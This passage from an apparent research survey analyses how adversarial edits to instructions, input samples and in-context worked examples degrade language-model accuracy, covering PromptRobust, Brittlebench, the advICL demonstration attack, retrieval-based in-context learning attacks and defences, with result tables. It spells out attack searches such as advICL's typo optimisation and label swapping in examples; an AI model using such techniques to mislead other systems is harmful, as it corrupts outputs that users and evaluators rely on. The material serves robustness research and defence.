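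In PromptRobust, worked examples cut the average loss from altered instructions by more than a third, but they gave no such protection against altered samples in GPT-3.5 or Llama2-7B. *Brittlebench* reports somewhat similar results. In four of its six open models, worked examples changed the loss from typos by less than 1.5 points, but that loss rose from 7.5 to 18.3 points in Qwen-32B.

This difference makes sense because worked examples repeat much of the information in the instruction but none of that in the sample. If it holds generally, adding worked examples to a combined attack should remove much of the harm from the adversarial instruction without changing the harm from the adversarial samples.

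### Which part of the prompt is most fragile

AdvGLUE and PromptRobust share several attack methods, so we can compare how the same method affects GPT-4 when applied to a sample and when applied to an instruction. The column for samples gives GPT-4's error rate in DecodingTrust, averaged over tasks. The column for instructions repeats PromptRobust's drop rates on clean samples.

| Attack | Errors when the sample is altered | Drop when the instruction is altered |
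|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (typos) | 9% | 3% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 25% | 18% |
| BERT-ATTACK (words that fit the context) | 24% | 27% |
| CheckList (random text) | 33% | −2% |
| StressTest (empty truths) | 37% | 3% |

The two columns aren't on the same scale. GPT-4 got about 12% of ordinary samples wrong, so the attack didn't cause all the errors in the first column. The attacks in the two columns also had different targets. Still, the contrast for added text is too large for these differences alone to explain. GPT-4 can ignore a random string at the end of an instruction, but a statement such as "and true is true" inside a sample becomes part of the text it has to judge.

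Zheng and colleagues used a language model to sort each sentence of longer prompts into one of five components: role, directive (what to do), additional information, output format, and worked examples. They then altered one component and left the rest unchanged. The alterations ranged from inserting symbols and swapping in synonyms to deleting the component.

Directives and additional information were the most vulnerable parts of the prompt, while roles and output formats were relatively robust. Averaged across GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and three open models, the attack method succeeded on 54% of biomedical questions, compared with 44% for PromptRobust's attacks, and on 74% of translations, compared with 67%.

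These rates are hard to compare with accuracy losses. Deleting the directive removes the task, so we should expect any model to fail. For translations, an attack counted as successful if the result scored below 20 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, but some translations from a clean prompt might also score below 20. Zheng and colleagues also kept only the 20% of altered prompts whose perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, had risen most. This favours the alterations that look least natural, although they describe the step as ensuring plausible language.

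None of the five components is specifically for the sample. An abstract that a question refers to would presumably count as additional information, so some of that component's vulnerability may be vulnerability to altered samples.

Zheng and colleagues never altered two components at once. When they call the two steps of their method (sorting the sentences and filtering by perplexity) complementary, they are describing how to build an attack, not claiming that attacks on two components compound.

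### Ordinary errors in more recent models

The GPT scores above come from 2023 models, so they don't show how current models perform. *Brittlebench* tests two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. It applies ordinary errors and rewordings to the questions without searching for the most harmful ones. Most of these changes alter the sample, while the system instruction, which specifies how to mark the answer, stays fixed. Adding a persona or an emotional phrase is closer to changing the instruction.

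| Alteration | Loss in Claude Opus 4.5 (from 78.6%) | Loss in GPT-5 (from 74.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Common words such as "of" deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Random runs of spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Words split | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Persona added | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Emotional phrase added | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Free paraphrase | −0.1 | 4.6 |
| Spaces before and after the text | −1.5 | −0.8 |

The typo setting is harsh, altering each word with 50% probability. The researchers asked GPT-5 to check whether the riskiest alterations had lost information, and it found only five failures in 2,400 questions. Human annotators mostly agreed with GPT-5's judgements on a smaller set. Like PromptRobust's evaluators, they saw each altered question beside its original.

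GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points on ten of the fifteen alterations. These losses are strangely similar, given that a paraphrase and a split word have little in common. Something in the test set-up may have contributed. An unusually lucky score on the clean questions is not a good explanation, since padding the text with spaces or new lines changed that score by no more than a point.

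Unusable replies clearly account for some of the weaker models' low scores. With worked examples in the input, putting quotation marks around the text reduced Llama 3.1-8B's score to 10.7%, below the 20% to 25% or so that guessing would achieve on most of the questions. In a separate test on programming problems, word-level alterations cut Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied split words such as "numbe r" into its code, so programs with sensible logic failed to run. Alterations that nobody designed as an attack can therefore produce near-zero scores even when the model has understood the task.

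Alterations can also improve a model's score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, added text such as personas raised Llama 3.3-70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6%. Nobody had attacked these problems, so a gain of this size can occur without one attack cancelling another.

*Brittlebench* also measures how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the version of a question rather than from the question itself. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question and P is its version, then

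$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

The first term is large when some questions are consistently easier than others, and the second is large when the model gets a question right in one version and wrong in another. If a model answers one question correctly in all four versions and another in only two, the total variance is 0.1875. Of this, 0.0625 comes from the difference between the questions and 0.125, or two thirds of the total, comes from the versions.

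This share was about half in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial models. These are upper bounds, because the researchers ran each version once and couldn't separate its effect from random variation between runs. The share also doesn't measure compounding, because an alteration adds to the second term whether it breaks the same number of answers everywhere or breaks only answers to difficult questions.

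Reasoning before answering helped Claude Opus 4.5 slightly, reducing its average loss across the three most harmful word-level alterations from 2.79 points to 2.38. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step had the opposite effect, raising PromptAttack's success rate on film reviews from 77.0% to 85.7%. The two results involve very different models and alterations. PromptAttack selects samples that succeed against the model, and longer reasoning may give a misleading detail more chances to affect the answer.

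Searching for harmful edits still does far more damage than ordinary errors, at least in small models. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* reports small edits to MMLU questions, chosen to change one model's answers while preserving those of others. They lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 44 points. Models not used in the search lost at most 10 points. A model can therefore be very fragile to edits that barely affect other models, and a test that uses attacks made for other models could miss most of this fragility. The results don't show how well adversarial samples usually transfer, because the search avoided edits that worked on several models.

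### Two alterations in the same input

*Brittlebench* tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with pairs of alterations, applied one after the other. The second alteration usually lowered accuracy further and rarely offset the first. Some pairs reduced accuracy by up to about 45%, which the paper describes as far more than any single alteration did.

To test for compounding, the combined loss should be compared with the sum of the single losses. Averaged over the six benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's largest single losses were 16.5 points from quotation marks and 8.5 from typos, which add up to 25 points. A combined loss of 45 points would be well above that. If 45% instead means a share of the original score, the loss would still be around 35 points, assuming a clean score near the model's average of 78.5%.

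The worst pairs probably did lose more accuracy than the two attacks' separate effects would predict, but the comparison is rough. The effect of quotation marks and other padding varied a lot between benchmarks and may have been larger than average on MMLU. Some pairs also seem to apply the same alteration twice. In a separate test on this model, accuracy dropped sharply as the number of quotation marks increased, so a very large loss might come from repeating one alteration.

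Most of these pairs alter the question twice. A persona combined with typos would come closest to altering both the instruction and the sample. The persona alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score by less than 0.1 points, so any sizeable extra loss from the combination would be easy to recognise as compounding.

The order of the two alterations also mattered, sometimes substantially. Order can matter when both alter the same text, because adding typos and then splitting words produces different text from doing the reverse. An instruction and a sample are separate texts, so the order of altering them can't matter unless one search uses the result of the other.

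## Adversarial worked examples combined with adversarial samples

An attacker can alter the worked examples, the E in [P, E, x], as well as the instruction and the sample. PromptRobust left the worked examples unaltered. Clean examples may make the task clear despite a damaged instruction, but altered ones may mislead the model about every sample that follows them.

### What clean worked examples restore

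Three worked examples cut the average loss from PromptRobust's altered instructions by more than a third, but the benefit varied a lot between tasks. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the loss fell from 43% to about 25%. It fell only from about 34% to 29% on RTE and from about 38% to 35% on WNLI. Three examples may be too few to show what counts as entailment. They may also leave out some labels. If a task has three equally common labels, three random examples will include all of them only 22% of the time.

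This comparison supports the first expectation, but only for clean samples. Zhu and colleagues also picked the three best instructions separately for inputs with and without examples, so the two groups may have started from different instructions. The results don't show whether clean examples still help when the samples are adversarial, or what effect altered examples would have.

Some evidence suggests that better worked examples help with adversarial samples. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) added a short explanation to each worked example and improved accuracy by over 6% on eight adversarial datasets. Methods that choose examples more carefully work well on ordinary test sets, but scored 8% lower than the explanations on these datasets.

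### How an attack on worked examples works

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, developed an attack called advICL, short for adversarial in-context learning. It alters only the texts of the worked examples. Their answers, the instruction I and the sample x stay the same. If y is the right label for x, the attack looks for changes δ₁ to δ_N that make y as improbable as possible:

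$$\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N} \; p\big(y \mid I,\,(x_1+\delta_1,\,y_1),\,\dots,\,(x_N+\delta_N,\,y_N),\,x\big)$$

Like PromptRobust's, the search starts with the most important words. For each one, it tries inserting a character, deleting one, swapping characters and replacing the whole word. It keeps the change that most lowers the probability of y, provided the altered example's similarity score with the original is at least 0.8. The search stops when the model gives a wrong answer or after a maximum number of steps. As with PromptAttack, the attack succeeds if it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

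In one case, typos in the examples, such as "Rievr" for "River", changed the model's label for a footballer's biography from "athlete" to "artist", even though the biography itself was unaltered.

advICL fits the examples to a single sample, so it gives up the main advantage of attacking a part of the input that many samples share. A second version fits them to 15 samples instead. It attacks these one after another for three rounds and keeps a new set of altered examples only if it lowers accuracy on the whole group. The table shows the accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, before and after each attack. The last column is for samples that the search never used.

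| Task | Worked examples | Fitted to each sample | Fitted to 15 other samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1 | 69.0% → 40.0% | 66.6% → 56.3% |
| SST-2 | 4 | 81.8% → 45.8% | 82.6% → 55.5% |
| SST-2 | 8 | 92.2% → 40.2% | 93.7% → 55.3% |
| RTE | 1 | 73.4% → 16.4% | 66.7% → 53.3% |
| RTE | 4 | 59.0% → 0.2% | 65.3% → 56.3% |
| RTE | 8 | 61.8% → 0.0% | 63.9% → 57.7% |

The researchers took whichever permitted label had the highest probability, so the zero on RTE doesn't come from unusable replies. LLaMA-7B was not much better than guessing on this task, so many of its correct answers probably had only a small lead in probability, which a few typos could reverse. The altered examples did little harm on new RTE samples but lowered accuracy on new film reviews almost to the level of guessing, so they can cause errors on samples that the attacker has never seen.

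Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that more worked examples make a model less robust. That may be partly because they set a separate similarity limit for each example, so an attacker with eight examples can change far more text than an attacker with one.

### Attacks on examples and on samples in the same model

Some systems choose worked examples for each sample by retrieving similar items from the training set. Yu, He and colleagues (2024) attacked such systems in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* and compared them with systems that use random examples. They used Llama-2-7B and six classification tasks, including SST-2, RTE and MNLI. They tested three retrievers: BM25, which looks for shared words, and SBERT and Instructor, which compare numerical representations of meaning. The table shows average attack success rates.

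| What the attack changes | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sample, with TextBugger | 54% | 50% |
| Sample, with TextFooler | 56% | 52% |
| Sample, with BERT-Attack | 68% | 60–63% |
| Text of the examples, with advICL | 24% | 28–31% |
| Answers of the examples | 89% | 89–91% |
| Answers of the examples, keeping the number of each label | 60% | 53–56% |
| Half of the available examples, replaced with unrelated news text | 4% | 5–6% |

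Rewording the sample did at least twice as much harm as rewording random examples. However, Yu and colleagues let advICL change at most 15% of the words, and on RTE and MNLI it could alter only one of the two texts in each example. With random examples, advICL succeeded on 14% of RTE items, compared with nearly 100% in its original tests with eight examples. The models and templates also differed, but limits on an attack can affect which part of the input looks more fragile.

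Swapping the answers worked much better, but it makes the examples wrong, so it is more like giving a model false information than exploiting a weakness in how it processes text. The swap also confused students, who got 63% of items right in a small test on RTE, compared with 88% when the attack only added irrelevant examples.

Retrieval gave some protection against attacks on samples, perhaps because similar examples make a garbled sample easier to interpret. Yu and colleagues also describe retrieval as more vulnerable to attacks on the examples, which is true for advICL. But averaged over all three attacks on examples, the attack success rate with retrieval was between 0.5 points lower and 1.5 points higher than with random examples.

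The examples that advICL altered didn't work on other models, while most of the other attacks still succeeded 15% to 40% of the time on models of similar size. So a test like the one on GPT-4, which reused attacks made for other models, would probably miss most of the harm that altered examples can do.

Neither team tested the combined condition of the four-cell design, in which advICL alters the examples and the model also receives adversarial samples. In a retrieval system, an altered sample may also cause the retriever to choose different examples, so the two attacks could interact in a way that is impossible with fixed examples.

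### Adversarial examples as practice

Yu and colleagues combined adversarial samples with another kind of adversarial example as a defence. They used TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack to alter training items, kept the versions that made the model answer incorrectly, and added them to the retrieval pool with their correct answers. They limited each input to one version of each item because the retriever otherwise tended to return several near-copies.

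All four accuracies for RTE are available for this defence. The scores on adversarial samples below are calculated from the success rates of the three sample attacks.

| Retriever | Ordinary pool, clean samples | Adversarial examples added, clean samples | Ordinary pool, adversarial samples | Both | Additive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 71.5% | 74.4% | 18.5% | 27.5% | 21.4% |
| SBERT | 72.2% | 72.2% | 8.5% | 29.9% | 8.5% |
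| Instructor | 73.3% | 71.3% | 12.8% | 20.2% | 10.8% |

The adversarial examples hardly affected accuracy on clean samples and raised it on adversarial ones by 7 to 21 points. The attacks on samples were still very damaging, since all the scores in the fifth column are far below chance. But with SBERT, the defence did slightly better than training the model on adversarial samples, which takes far more resources.

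*On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model* (2023), a study of a system that turns sentences into formal queries, gives two reasons why one might have expected a worse result. An input has room for only a few adversarial examples, and reading them doesn't update the model's parameters. Retrieval eases the first problem by picking the examples most relevant to each sample.

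This defence and advICL differ in the goal of their search. TextFooler alters an item so that the model mislabels that item. When the altered item then appears as a worked example with the right answer, it gives the model practice with garbled text. advICL alters an example so that the model mislabels a different text, the sample. Both methods produce "adversarial worked examples", but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on a combined attack.

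### Altering both in fifteen open models

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on sentiment analysis, using all four combinations of original and altered worked examples and samples. The altered items were handwritten ones from AdvGLUE in which a small edit reverses the meaning. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" becomes "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", which changes the label from positive to negative. These items are altered but not adversarial in the strict sense, because the correct label changes with the text and nobody searched for edits that fool a particular model.

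Each input had 32 worked examples. The scores are averages over 100 random selections of examples.

| Model | Both clean | Only examples altered | Only samples altered | Both altered | Additive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 56.9% | 48.0% | 88.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9% | 66.0% | 62.6% | 85.6% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 37.3% | 99.2% | 37.3% |
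| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 92.0% | 46.1% | 93.9% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Gemma-4-2B | 99.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 28.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100.0% | 92.1% | 39.2% | 15.8% | 31.3% |

In 11 of the 15 models, accuracy was higher with both the worked examples and the samples altered than with only the samples altered. Most strikingly, Llama-2-7B got 88.7% right with both altered, although each change alone reduced it to roughly the level of guessing. The natural explanation is that examples with reversed meanings prepare the model for samples with reversed meanings.

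Only Qwen3.5-2B shows clear compounding, scoring about 15 points below the additive baseline. Because it had to choose a permitted label, it must have given most of the altered sentences the opposite label. A model that responded to "wonderful" and ignored "can't" would do that, but it is strange that this happened more often after 32 correctly labelled examples of such sentences. The test set is also small. Scores without worked examples are all multiples of 1/110, which suggests it has 110 sentences, probably with very similar wording.

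Clean examples did not always help either, and they lowered accuracy on altered samples in 11 of the 15 models. Llama-2-7B got 93.6% of the altered sentences right without any examples, almost twice its score after 32 clean ones. The clean examples may have taught the models a shortcut that works only when no edit has reversed the meaning. Clean examples can make up for a damaged instruction, but in a combined attack they could worsen the harm from the altered samples.

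Mixing clean and altered examples worked better for most models. With 8 of the 32 examples altered, no model lost more than 1.5 points on clean samples, and 13 of the 15 improved on altered ones, with Qwen2.5-32B rising from 37.3% to 85.2%.

Qiu and colleagues explain these results by supposing that a model gives each example i a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1. The total weight of the altered examples is

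$$m = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{altered}} w_i$$

If two of four examples are altered and have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, m is 0.8, even though only half the examples are altered. A higher m makes the model treat the sample more like an altered one, which causes errors if the sample is clean and helps if it is altered. The same correct example can therefore be harmful in one input and useful in another. This is more a description of the results than a tested mechanism, since the researchers didn't measure the weights. It also doesn't fit the results for the two small models that did worse when both parts were altered.

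An example's position seems to affect how much weight it gets, but not in the same way for every model. With 28 of the 32 examples altered and the clean ones placed first, farthest from the sample, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% on clean samples, compared with 72.9% when the examples were in random order. Llama-3.1-8B did better with the clean examples first, scoring 92.8% compared with 88.6% in random order.

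A test on mathematics problems is closer to an adversarial attack, because the edits left the right answers unchanged. Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to 16 worked examples, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there were. On the harder problems, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B versions lost no accuracy. The test problems contained no added numbers, so it remains unknown whether these examples would have helped with problems that did.
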